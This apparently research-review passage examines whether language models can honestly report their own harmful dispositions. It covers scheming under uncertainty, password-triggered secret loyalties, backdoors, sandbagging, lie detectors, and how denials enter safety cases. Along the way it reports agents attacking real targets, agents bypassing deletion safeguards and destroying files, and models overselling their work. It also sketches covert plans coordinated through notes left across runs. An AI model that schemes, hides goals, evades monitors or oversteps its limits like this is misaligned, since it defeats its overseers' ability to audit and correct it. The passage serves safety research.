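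*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B was fine-tuned on 30,000 questions about its own replies, and GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's. If the training examples were all that mattered, GPT-4o should have done at least as well, since it was the more capable model. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. When the roles were swapped, GPT-4o predicted its own replies correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama.

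The predictions also followed changes in behaviour. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data included no questions about the model's own conduct. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer output, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of the main character in a story. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether it would change its answer under pressure, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

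Similarity, rather than introspection, might explain even the successful self-predictions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* discusses work which found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond being most similar to itself. If so, a close relative of Llama might predict Llama's behavior almost as well as Llama does.

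Other experiments have found no privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a different model could judge the temperature just as well from the same prompt and sentence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how they would respond if a prompt were different. Both improved, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the overall results on privileged access as mixed.

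### Why a rate may be harder than a reply

Binder's questions concern one reply to a prompt that the model can read. Blandfort and Pawar ask about many replies. If $M(x)$ is the model's reply to prompt $x$, $f$ is the property in question and $D$ is a range of situations, the two quantities are

$$f(M(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[f(M(x))\big]$$

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis about why predicting a rate of behavior across situations is harder for a model than predicting its reply to one prompt. When a model reads a prompt, the computation that produces its reply already holds information about that reply, so training only has to connect this information to the model's prediction. The weights determine how the model responds to each situation, but no single computation represents the rate across them. Anyone can calculate that rate by running the model on many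 situations, but a model answering a question about the rate runs only on that question.

The results fit this hypothesis when they repeated Binder's training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports of rates barely improved, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern. Predicting one's next reply and knowing how one tends to behave seem to be separate abilities.

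The hypothesis allows a model to report traits that show in most answers, because a taste for gambling can influence the reply that describes it. It should apply more to conduct that varies with the situation. If the Halden assistant were shown a request from Halden, it might correctly predict that its code would lack an input check. If it were asked in how many of 100 coding requests it would leave a vulnerability, it would have to average over requests it can't see. Only one request in ten thousand comes from Halden, so the correct answer would round to zero anyway, which makes a question about rates a poor way to find a rare habit even in a model that knows itself perfectly.

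### Training on a model's own record

A developer could measure a model's behaviour and then train the model on the results. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using a public collection of yes/no questions on 151 topics. They measured how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This gap varies widely between models, so predicting a model's gap should require knowledge of that model.

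On 40 topics left out of the training, the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's predicted and actual gap rose from 0.76 to 0.95. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, because the same weights produce both the behaviour and the description. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions partly described its old behaviour, which they fitted better (0.95) than its new behaviour (0.85).

Blandfort and Pawar make the same point about Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour changed the most, but their figures don't seem to support it. Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74), much as the predictions of Binder's models matched their changed replies. The lag between a model's conduct and its self-description therefore seems to vary. A developer would need to measure the behaviour again after this kind of training, and perhaps repeat the training if the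 description no longer fits.

It is also surprising that Gemma and Qwen predicted their own gaps with correlations of about 0.76 before any training, far above anything in the main results. This seems to count against the claim that models have no access to their rates. However, the prompts included example questions, and the answers were a single word, so the models could perhaps work out how they would answer the examples and generalise from there. That is closer to Binder's task than to predicting how often one would lie under pressure.

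Self-reports about demographic bias improved, but those about exam accuracy and sycophancy did not improve consistently. Some of the improvement on demographic bias came from the models becoming more typical. For Gemma, the correlation between self-report and behaviour rose by 0.41, but the correlation between *other* models' behaviour and Gemma's also rose by 0.12, which can't be due to self-knowledge.

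### Decision weights and stated preferences

The decision weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are a harder case for the sceptics, because a weight sums up many choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, had the models choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character chose the option with the highest total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

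where $o_i$ is how the option scores on attribute $i$, for instance ceiling height, and $\omega_i$ is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. The researchers estimated from new choices which weights the models were really using. The weights that the models reported correlated with these at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Copies without the fine-tuning scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

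After training on correct reports for half of the characters, the models scored about 0.75 on the other half. They also became better at reporting weights that nobody had planted, with GPT-4o improving from 0.46 to 0.71. Reporting unplanted weights is closer to auditing an ordinary model. Unlike the planted weights in the main result, though, these weights probably follow common sense, so another model might guess them as well.

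Models can report the weight they give to ceiling height when choosing between flats, perhaps because that weight affects every such choice, so a model may represent it each time it imagines choosing. But nothing about a single conversation requires a model to represent the rate at which it gives way to users.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the preferences, which the models then retrieve without examining their choices. Plunkett and colleagues leave this possibility open. Such a fact could become outdated if later training changed the choices but not the stored description.

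*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the stated preferences of five models also predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but the results for task performance were mixed. This is roughly what one would expect if self-report works best when the behaviour resembles the answer. Saying that one prefers something is very similar to recommending it to a user, but not to working less hard for something one dislikes.

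A model may not act on its preferences, even if they are consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices between options such as countries or policies. The rankings predicted about 94% of further choices, but the paper reports a gap between such preferences and behaviour.

The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | What the model must predict or report | Result | Comparison |
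|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short reply to a visible prompt | 48.5% correct | 31.8% for another model trained on the same task |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether it would change an answer under pressure | 74.5% correct | 76.5% for another model trained on the same task |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights that affect every choice | Correlation of 0.54 | 0.10 for the model without the planted weights |
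| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour, with the exact items visible | Correlation of 0.24 | 0.28 for the same question about AI agents in general |

The numbers measure different things, so only the comparisons within each row are meaningful. Models seem to do best when the reply is short and what they must report operates within a single reply. The type of training also matters. Binder's models practised predicting themselves and Plunkett's had newly planted preferences, while the models in Blandfort and Pawar's main experiment had neither advantage. Even after practice, a model was no better than an outsider at predicting its own sycophancy, which an auditor would care about.

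Blandfort and Pawar propose two experiments that would help settle the matter. In one, a model would write out its response to a test item before converting it into a prediction, which would show whether models can simulate themselves but don't do so unprompted. In the other, researchers would search an open model's internals for a signal of how often it behaves in a given way. Finding the signal would mean that the model has the information but doesn't report it, while its absence would mean that the model couldn't report its rates accurately even if it answered honestly.

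### Familiar tests and well-behaved models

The score measures whether a model can predict which subjects it misbehaves on more often, not whether it can predict how often it misbehaves overall. A model that gives way 40% of the time overall, and predicts 40% for every subject, would score zero. The low correlations therefore don't show that models can't predict their general tendencies, although the understatement in the table of biases suggests that they often get those wrong too.

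All nine tests are public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Blandfort and Pawar argue that this should make the questions easier and so strengthens their negative result. Such exposure could also have made the models behave more alike, which would raise the 0.53 for other models' behaviour.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would for real users. This is especially plausible when a scenario includes conspicuous forbidden tools. A model's prediction might then match its behaviour in use but not in the test, or the reverse, and the study cannot show which.

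Self-predictions are hardest to assess in the safest models. In the extreme scenarios, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in any of the 24 conditions, with 20 attempts in each. The researchers had to leave these results out because there was no variation to predict. The models' predictions of near-zero rates might have been accurate, but 480 attempts are too few to rule out a rate of about half a percent.

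## Whether dangerous misalignment requires a model that knows of it

A model that can't predict how often it would give way to a user may also be unable to predict much worse behavior. How much this should trouble an auditor depends on whether a model has to know its own goal to do serious damage. If it does, an honest model could report that goal, and the auditor would mainly need to worry about lying. If it doesn't, even an honest answer might leave out the most serious harm.

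Most of this dispute is argument about hypothetical models, and nobody has identified a deployed model that fits them.

### Situations a model does not foresee

In *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, Alexa Pan calls an AI misaligned only if it pursues goals fairly coherently across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. The Halden assistant probably doesn't qualify, because it has one bad habit with one customer. To know of its misalignment, an AI must be able to predict its egregious behaviour with some confidence. It could fail to predict this behaviour because it never thinks of the situation that would trigger it, or because it can't tell how it would act until it is in that situation. Its tendencies might also change after it meets something new, and then it would have to predict that change.

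If developers filtered stories about AI takeovers out of the training data, the resulting model might never think of seizing power, and would behave well, until it noticed an obvious opportunity. It might then consider the idea and decide to try. If an auditor had asked earlier whether it planned to take power, it would have truthfully said no, but that answer would have been a poor guide to its later behavior.

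In other examples, the later goal may not exist yet when the auditor asks. A model's goals might change after it reasons at length about philosophy or learns how humans have treated AIs. Pan also describes a model with a secret loyalty that a password activates. The model may be unaware of the loyalty until it sees the password, much as the backdoored models could not name their triggers.

An auditor can do more about some of these cases than others. If the model never thought of an opportunity, the auditor can describe one and ask what the model would do, though the model may still understate the danger, as Blandfort and Pawar's models did with blackmail. To ask a similar question about the password case, the auditor would need the password, which whoever planted the loyalty has kept secret.

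### Scheming on a guess

One objection is that a model unaware of its misalignment can't scheme, and that scheming is what makes misalignment dangerous. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming as misalignment with covert behaviour, such as sandbagging and strategic deception. It seems a model would have to know what it wants before it could hide it.

Pan disagrees, because a model could scheme without knowing whether it has a goal that reaches beyond the current task. During training, it might reason that if it has such a goal, it will be better able to pursue it after the developers deploy it, and that if it doesn't, it loses nothing by doing well in training. It would therefore try to do well. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether they will want children might freeze their eggs.

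Let $p$ be the model's credence that it has a long-term goal, $G$ the value of gaining influence if it does, and $c$ the cost of acting this way if it doesn't. The bet is worth making when

$$pG>(1-p)c$$

If $c$ is close to zero, a very small $p$ is enough.

This explains good behaviour in training better than it explains an attack, because a decent model would lose a great deal by sabotaging its developers and nothing by passing its tests. At $p=0.05$, sabotage would be worthwhile only if the possible gain were more than 19 times the possible loss. So a model that starts with a guess would probably need to become more certain of its goal before doing anything drastic. Pan expects that this could happen late, perhaps well into a takeover attempt. Power is useful for most goals, so the model can put off deciding which goal it has. Its thinking about goals may also be delayed because training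 may penalise long trains of thought and monitors may detect such thinking. In *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (April 2026), Pan also expects early schemers to be highly uncertain about what they would value on reflection. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects the same of many misaligned AIs, except those with clearly self-regarding preferences.

However, a model that bets in this way knows that it is uncertain and why it is behaving well, and it could report both in an interview if it were honest. It might truthfully answer "probably not" if asked whether it is misaligned, so the auditor would do better to ask whether it ever behaves well in order to be deployed. But admitting this would defeat the purpose of the bet, so the main obstacle would be dishonesty rather than ignorance.

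Models that don't scheme are better candidates for honest ignorance. Pan mentions models that seek high scores in training, and "kludges", messy collections of drives that depend on the context. Such models may act on rules of thumb without being able to predict what they would do in other situations. They could still be good at hacking or persuasion, even if they are bad at examining themselves.

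Pan finds it plausible, but not certain, that such a model would misbehave once, notice, and conclude that it was misaligned. Copies of a model may not remember what other copies did, and cheating on a task is not strong evidence that a model would try to take over. Inoculation prompting could weaken the inference further, because a model learns less about itself from cheating that its developers allowed.

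### One plan, many separate runs

Cooney and colleagues suggest, however, that the most dangerous misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, because the model would have to carry out a sophisticated strategy over many separate runs without being caught. They also point out that a single dangerous act can be hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Evidence that the model held a misaligned goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm.

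Suppose a plan to corrupt the training of the next model works only if the current model recognises its part and keeps quiet about it in each of 20 runs. If it does so independently with probability $q$ in each run, the plan works with probability $q^{20}$, which is about 12% when $q$ is 0.9 and 82% when $q$ is 0.99. Such a plan therefore needs the model to be aware of it in nearly every run, and a model that is so reliably aware might well be aware of it during an interview too.

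A harm that takes only one act has very different requirements. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance per run of destroying a customer's data, then over 10,000 runs the chance of at least one such act is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{10{,}000}>99.99\%$$

No run has to know about any other, or about the general tendency. (The numbers in both examples are invented, and real runs would not be fully independent.)

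Some harms build up over many runs without a plan. If the Halden assistant left a hole in every program it wrote for a year, Halden's systems would end up badly exposed, even though no run had aimed at that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar possible disaster, in which developers hand more and more alignment research to AI agents that are not scheming. Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so errors go unnoticed. A convincing but misleading safety assessment may then lead the developers to deploy a misaligned system. The agents could honestly say that they never meant to deceive anyone.

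The two papers share an author, Geoffrey Irving, and their arguments are compatible. Cooney and colleagues limit their claim to one class of harms, qualify it with "may", and accept that other misaligned models could be too unaware of their goals to report them.

Even a long covert plan might require a model to know the goal only in the runs that carry it out. One run could leave a note in a code comment or a shared file, and later runs would learn the goal by reading it. A fresh copy interviewed by an auditor would not have the note, so it might not know the goal.

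Some trained models carry a hidden belief into new contexts. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was of a particular gender and to deny knowing it. They then tested the models on tasks unlike those in training, such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on one base model used the belief in 60% of cases, and those built on a newer one used it in 78%. The model trained to underperform at maths in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. But an earlier model, which other researchers had trained to treat the user as female, assumed a male user 23% of the time.

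So current models can be broadly aware of a hidden belief. But the newer model organisms were trained on reasoning that stated the belief, so they can't show whether accidental misalignment would come with the same awareness.

### Knowing only after the trigger

Cooney and colleagues count a model's false statement as a lie only if the model knows the truth in the context where it makes the statement, whereas some other researchers require only that it hold the contrary belief in *some* context. The difference matters for the model with a secret loyalty. Once the password is in the prompt, the model may know whom it serves and plan accordingly. Without the password, it may sincerely tell an auditor that it serves its developer. The model would then know its goal when it is dangerous, even though it could not have reported that goal to the auditor.

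A commenter on Pan's essay reached a similar conclusion by dropping the requirement that a misaligned AI be coherent across contexts. A model may take on many characters, and a character that can introspect well on its current state may have no access to what another character would want. The commenter thought this made the argument very easy to believe, and Pan agreed.

A model may be unaware of its misalignment even after the trigger appears. Cooney and colleagues warn that most model organisms that need a password to perform well may be responding by reflex, with no sense that they are deceiving anyone. A reflex seems less plausible for a loyalty that has to work in unfamiliar situations, because the model must represent whom it serves to work out what would help them. But a person who enters the password in every run can do the planning and give the model instructions each time. The model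 would then need to know very little, even for a plot that lasted months.

The comparison with and without the cue, suggested for conditional misalignment, would also work on a model organism that has such a loyalty but no concealment training. Researchers would add tasks that require planning to benefit whoever the model is loyal to. If the model planned well and described its loyalty only when the password was present, that would show that a model can be aware enough to scheme and still have nothing to report in an ordinary interview.

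### A guess of 4.5%

Pan thinks that most misaligned AIs would know of their misalignment, and offers very quick guesses at three conditions for one that doesn't. The AI can't learn its values by introspection (25%). It can't learn them by thinking about its past behaviour or about imagined situations (30%). Finally, humans can discover its values through experiments and the AI can't (60%). The product is

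$$0.25\times0.30\times0.60=4.5\%$$

A self-report audit doesn't need the last condition, which is there because Pan's definition compares the AI's knowledge with its overseers'. An AI that doesn't know its goals can't report them, whether or not its overseers know them. Without that condition, the estimate rises to 7.5%.

The first two conditions are also probably correlated, since a model with poor access to its own states may be poor at reflecting on them. If low introspection raised the chance of low reflection from 30% to 60%, the estimate for an audit would be 15%. The 25% chance of low introspection looks low for current models, which have little advantage in predicting their own behavior across situations. However, Pan was estimating for near-future AIs, which may be better at it.

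These figures apply only to AIs that are already misaligned in Pan's demanding sense, and they leave out narrow habits like Halden's. So none of them is the chance that a harmful disposition would go unreported.

### Asking a model to reflect

An auditor might try to make the model aware of its dispositions by having it think at length about what it would want if it had more power or more time. The model might discover something about itself, but it might also form a new goal.

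The discussion of *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* includes an example in which software keeps reminding a coding agent of the user's task, so the agent treats solving that task as its main goal. Eventually the agent notices reasons to think its real goal is something else. One could say that its goal has changed, or that it had been wrong about its goal all along.

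Fresh copies of the model could help to show whether reflection reveals a goal the model already had or creates a new one. Researchers would have one set of copies reflect and state a goal, then give a second set, which had not reflected, choices where that goal makes a difference. If the second set favoured the goal more than other models do, the reflection probably revealed an existing leaning. If not, the goal depends on the reflection, but it could still be harmful. When nearly all the reflecting copies state the same goal, the model has a stable tendency to arrive at it, and could do so in any long task that gives it time to think. Goals that differ from copy to copy would more likely be inventions.

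Existing experiments don't test this directly. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts in 54 runs, and certain stated values stayed very stable. But GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary of values for more than 100 rounds in which a blind judge could not tell its changes apart, so some of the stability may mean only that little was changing. The paper also cautions that stable statements don't guarantee aligned behaviour. Preliminary tests for *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* (2024) were more worrying. Larger and more capable models had less stable preferences and more often stepped back to reconsider their work. Those models are now old, and neither experiment compared reflecting copies with unreflecting ones.

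Reflection could also do damage. The same work on unreflective alignment tentatively favours AIs whose good behaviour doesn't depend on having examined their goals, partly because developers would otherwise have to get the AI's values exactly right. An interview that leads a model to examine its goals works against that approach. Pan adds that convincing an AI that it has a misaligned goal could make it more dangerously coherent. Being open about the goal might help humans offer the AI a deal, but the AI could also lose its reason to keep doing useful work while pretending to be aligned. Such interviews would be safer on isolated copies whose conclusions don't reach the deployed model.

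### What has happened so far

The closest real cases are two reported incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during cybersecurity tests. In a later post, Pan notes that the agents sometimes seemed to think that parts of their environment, including the people they were attacking, were simulated or part of the test. Anthropic described the cases it reported as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Pan argues that consistent egregious behaviour should count as an alignment failure if it comes from a tendency to form unreasonable beliefs, meaning false beliefs that don't respond properly to evidence, even when the model holds them sincerely.

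If the agents were sincere, an auditor who asked them beforehand whether they would attack real people could have received an honest but wrong "no". But there is reason to doubt their sincerity. Pan does, and the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often continued a similar attack even though they could recognise its harm. The Claude agents may likewise have had that knowledge without acting on it. Pan considers the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, more clearly an alignment failure, partly because those agents did not seem to be acting on important false beliefs.

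Smaller misdeeds are easier to find. *Scheming in the wild* reports coding agents that bypassed deletion safeguards and destroyed important files. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws on the author's own use and other people's impressions, describes models that do sloppy work and oversell it. A model that oversells its work may believe its own summary. None of this behavior requires a goal that lasts beyond the task. These cases therefore support the claim that models can do harm without a long-term plan, but they provide little evidence about hidden goals.

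There is also little evidence of models that do know they are misaligned. Pan finds it unclear whether any model so far deeply understands this through introspection. One model that learned to cheat in training seemed to know that it wanted to cheat and that Anthropic would object, but it was less clear whether the model expected to do anything egregious later.

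## How much an interview adds to a safety case

Nobody knows how many dangerous models would be aware of their own goals, but a developer still has to decide how far to trust a model that denies having dangerous goals. The developer can set out that decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The model's denial can be part of that evidence, but its value depends on whether a model with dangerous goals would also deny having them.

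### What a denial is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before the interview, that the model has a certain harmful disposition $D$. The sensitivity $s$ is the probability that a model with the disposition reports it when asked. The false-confession rate $f$ is the probability that a model without the disposition claims to have it. After a denial, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(D\mid \text{denial})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

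Suppose, with invented figures, that $p$ is 10% and $f$ is 5%. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the disposition and 900 don't, and 855 of the 900 deny having it. If the sensitivity is 90%, 10 of the 100 also deny it, so the probability that a model has the disposition after denying it is 10/865, or about 1.2%. If the sensitivity is 5%, 95 of the 100 deny it, and the probability is 95/950, which is the 10% the auditor started with. In that case the interview adds nothing, because models with the disposition are as likely to deny it as models without it.

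Honest models could fall anywhere in this range. If disclosure depends on four conditions that each hold 90% of the time, the interview's sensitivity is about 66%, and a model that denies having the disposition still has about a 3.9% chance of having it.

### Dispositions that no question reaches

A single figure for sensitivity can average over two very different groups of dispositions. Suppose half of the 10% comes from dispositions that the model reports 90% of the time, such as writing insecure code for everyone. The other half comes from dispositions it can't report, such as a backdoor it doesn't know about. When an auditor asks about one of these, the model answers as a harmless model would, and confesses 5% of the time by chance.

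| Case | Models with the disposition that deny it, out of 1,000 | Probability after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable, sensitivity 90% | 10 | 1.2% |
| Half reportable, sensitivity 90% for that half | 52.5 | 5.8% |
| Half reportable, sensitivity 100% for that half | 47.5 | 5.3% |
| None reportable | 95 | 10% |

Perfect questioning of the reportable half barely helps. If $u$ is the part of the prior that lies in unreportable dispositions, the lowest probability that any denial can reach is

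$$\frac{u}{1-p+u}$$

which is 0.05/0.95 here. The false-confession rate cancels out, because unaware models and harmless ones deny equally often. To get below 5.3%, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's knowledge, or a way of making more dispositions reportable. Introspection adapters may do the latter, at the price of many false reports.

Someone who measured sensitivity only on reportable dispositions would put 1.2% in the safety case instead of the correct 5.8%. This mistake would be easy to make because the model organisms that describe themselves best tend to have traits that show in most of their answers. The even split between reportable and unreportable dispositions is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

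### Asking again

An auditor who gets a denial can repeat the question, but the repeated denials are not independent evidence. Suppose three in ten models with a disposition know of it and always say so, while the other seven don't know and answer like harmless models. One denial multiplies the odds that a model has the disposition by 0.7, which lowers the probability from 10% to 7.2%. If the auditor treated ten denials as independent, she would multiply by 0.7 ten times and arrive at 0.3%. The probability should stay at 7.2%, because the first denial already ruled out the models that know, and the rest answer like harmless models however often she asks.

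Asking more questions helps when different questions fail for different reasons, as when the Halden assistant recognises its habit in one wording but not in another. But if the problem appears only during a coding task, a hundred differently worded questions in an ordinary chat will all miss it for the same reason.

Extra questions also give a harmless model more chances to confess falsely. If the chance of a false confession is 5% per question, ten independent questions would produce at least one about 40% of the time. A safety case should therefore use the rates of true and false confessions for the whole interview. Researchers can estimate these by running the same interview on model organisms that have the disposition and on models that don't.

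### False confessions to direct questions

A false-confession rate of 5% is too low for some models. Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, with no planted objective, 22 yes/no questions. They count four false confessions, although they list five. Llama said that it had a hidden objective, a goal that users were not meant to know, and a hidden goal related to how people evaluate it. It also said that it had been trained to conceal its motivations and that it aimed to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

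Six of the 22 questions are about ordinary aims, such as being helpful, and the right answer to them is "yes". On the other 16 questions, which are incriminating, the false-confession rate is 25% or 31%, depending on which count is correct.

The replica of the organism that exploits reward-model biases answered the same questions. Eleven of those in the published table ask about something that is true of the replica and false of the ordinary Llama. The replica said yes to three of them and the ordinary Llama to four, so at face value a denial would be slight evidence that a model *had* the hidden objective. But eleven questions are very few, and the replica was trained to conceal the objective, so its denials don't show that it was unaware of it.

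Some other models falsely confess much less often than Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues also asked models 11 questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B gave three false confessions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave six, while Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave none. On 40 questions about each of four AuditBench habits, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 17.5 to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so 0 to 2.5% of the time.

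One sandbagging model organism built on Llama gave the incriminating answer to 10 of the 11 questions. Three were correct, including one about underperforming on a set of school maths problems. The other seven were false, including claims that its training had taught it to attack humanity and to smuggle out its own weights. An auditor who investigated the most alarming answers first would have started with false ones.

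The next table keeps the prior at 10% and the sensitivity at 90%, and changes only the false-confession rate.

| False-confession rate | Probability after a denial | Probability after a confession |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.1% | 80% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 33% |

If a model sometimes confesses falsely, its confessions are much weaker evidence, but its denials are about as informative as before. Training for honesty may not remove all false confessions. The model that Li and colleagues trained to report its objectives still mentioned a decoy objective in 10 to 30% of interrogations.

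A low false-confession rate isn't reassuring by itself, either, because a model that denies everything never confesses falsely, yet its denials provide no evidence. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested had a flattering bias that led them to deny sycophancy and the use of forbidden tools almost every time. A developer therefore needs both the sensitivity and the false-confession rate for the same model and questions.

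### Two hopes for lie detectors

A developer who doubts a denial might check it with a lie detector, a tool that estimates whether a model believes its own statement. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for such tools. The *weak hope* is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The *strong hope* is that it will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that the model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. A safety case that relied on a denial would need something like the strong hope to be true.

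They tested four detectors:

- A judge model reads the whole transcript, including the model's reasoning, and rates how likely it is that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity while it writes true or false statements.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which they developed, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the internal activity at the point where it answers yes or no.
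- The unrelated-questions method asks 50 other yes/no questions after the suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

They first used prompts that told models to lie about trivia. Across 31 open models, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. They then tried the detectors on 13 model organisms they had trained to hide something, such as a habit of inventing academic citations. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing would score 0.5.

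| Detector | Lying because the prompt says to | Lying after training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The judge's 0.82 partly reflects how the researchers made the organisms. They discarded any sampled response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which gives an obvious advantage to a judge that reads the reasoning. The judge might do much worse on a model that never wrote its goal down.

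The other detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also scored about 0.5 when the researchers simply prompted a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so they may not suit this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 in that test, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

Even 0.82 falls well short of the strong hope. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a denial is a lie, and the judge is equally accurate on lies and honest answers. If the judge finds no lie, the chance of a lie falls to about 9%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot achieve the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

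A perfect lie detector would still pass a sincere denial from a model that doesn't know its own disposition. If the Halden assistant believes that it treats every customer alike, it isn't lying when it says so. In the example where half of the dispositions are unreportable, a perfect detector would leave the probability at 5.3%.

Cooney and colleagues sketch a safety-case argument for claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to escape". It takes the rate at which a detector misses lies in tests and assumes the same rate holds in real use. They identify several gaps in this argument. Researchers must prove what the test models believe, models may behave differently because they recognise the test, and the tests may be easier than the cases that frontier training produces.

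To conclude that the model doesn't have the goal, a developer must also argue that the model's beliefs about itself match its actual dispositions. That argument is easier to defend for a covert plan spread over many separate runs, because such a plan may require the model to know its goal. The argument is much weaker for a narrow habit.

An interview is easier to test than a lie detector in one respect. Researchers testing a lie detector have to show that a model organism believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a kind of lie detection. They can measure an interview's sensitivity once they have shown that the organism has the disposition, because failing to report it counts as a miss whether the organism was lying or unaware.

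### What Anthropic relied on for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that its model Claude Mythos Preview would act harmfully on its own. The main sources of evidence it lists for the model's alignment are an alignment audit, trial use inside the company, checks on training data and environments, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act covertly. Direct self-report is not among them, though the audit did include attempts to make the model display hidden goals, and some of these may have been direct questions.

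Two supporting tests do depend on what the model says. In one, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring of their work. The models didn't mention the weaknesses Anthropic had in mind, and Anthropic thinks they would be unlikely to exploit these competently unless the prompt gave details. This argument has the same problem as asking a model for its trigger, because a model that can't name a weakness when asked might still recognise it during a task.

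In the other test, an investigator agent used a long conversation to try to extract a secret password from a model that had been told never to reveal it. No recent Claude model kept the password reliably. Anthropic uses this and other evidence that its models have limited ability to keep secrets to argue that a model with coherent misaligned goals would probably have revealed them during the audit.

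The audit found no such goals. Anthropic considers three explanations: the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, it has some and hid them, or it has some that the tests didn't bring out clearly or often enough. Poor secret-keeping is evidence against hiding, but it has little bearing on tendencies that the tests never brought out, because a model can't reveal tendencies it has no information about.

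Anthropic accepts that some of this risk remains, and expects backdoors planted through poisoned training data to be especially hard to catch. Its main safeguard is the record of real use inside the company, which probably includes chances for the model to cause the harms Anthropic worries about most. That record is a reasonable safeguard against sabotage at Anthropic, but it would do little to reveal a habit like the Halden one unless employees happened to send requests like Halden's.

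In one exercise, Anthropic trained an organism to start putting bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, but did not train it to avoid mentioning this. The alignment audit still missed the habit, although audits had caught the misaligned models in all previous exercises of this kind. Anthropic doesn't say whether the auditors asked the organism about its habits, so the case isn't a clean test of self-report.

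Anthropic's monitoring of its models did detect the harmful behaviour, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data behind it. Those tools also reliably detected the datasets Anthropic took from earlier research on emergent misalignment, which matters because some models trained on such data describe themselves as aligned. But the tools can't be expected to catch everything. Anthropic notes that misalignment can also come from examples that each look harmless, as the Halden transcripts might.

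Anthropic makes limited use of self-report in training. Some training environments start after the model has apparently misbehaved and train it to admit what went wrong. As with OpenAI's confessions, the model learns to report an act that it can see.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for its previous models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it later raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents were things models had done, and Anthropic does not seem to have relied on any model's description of itself.

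### A less favourable view from outside

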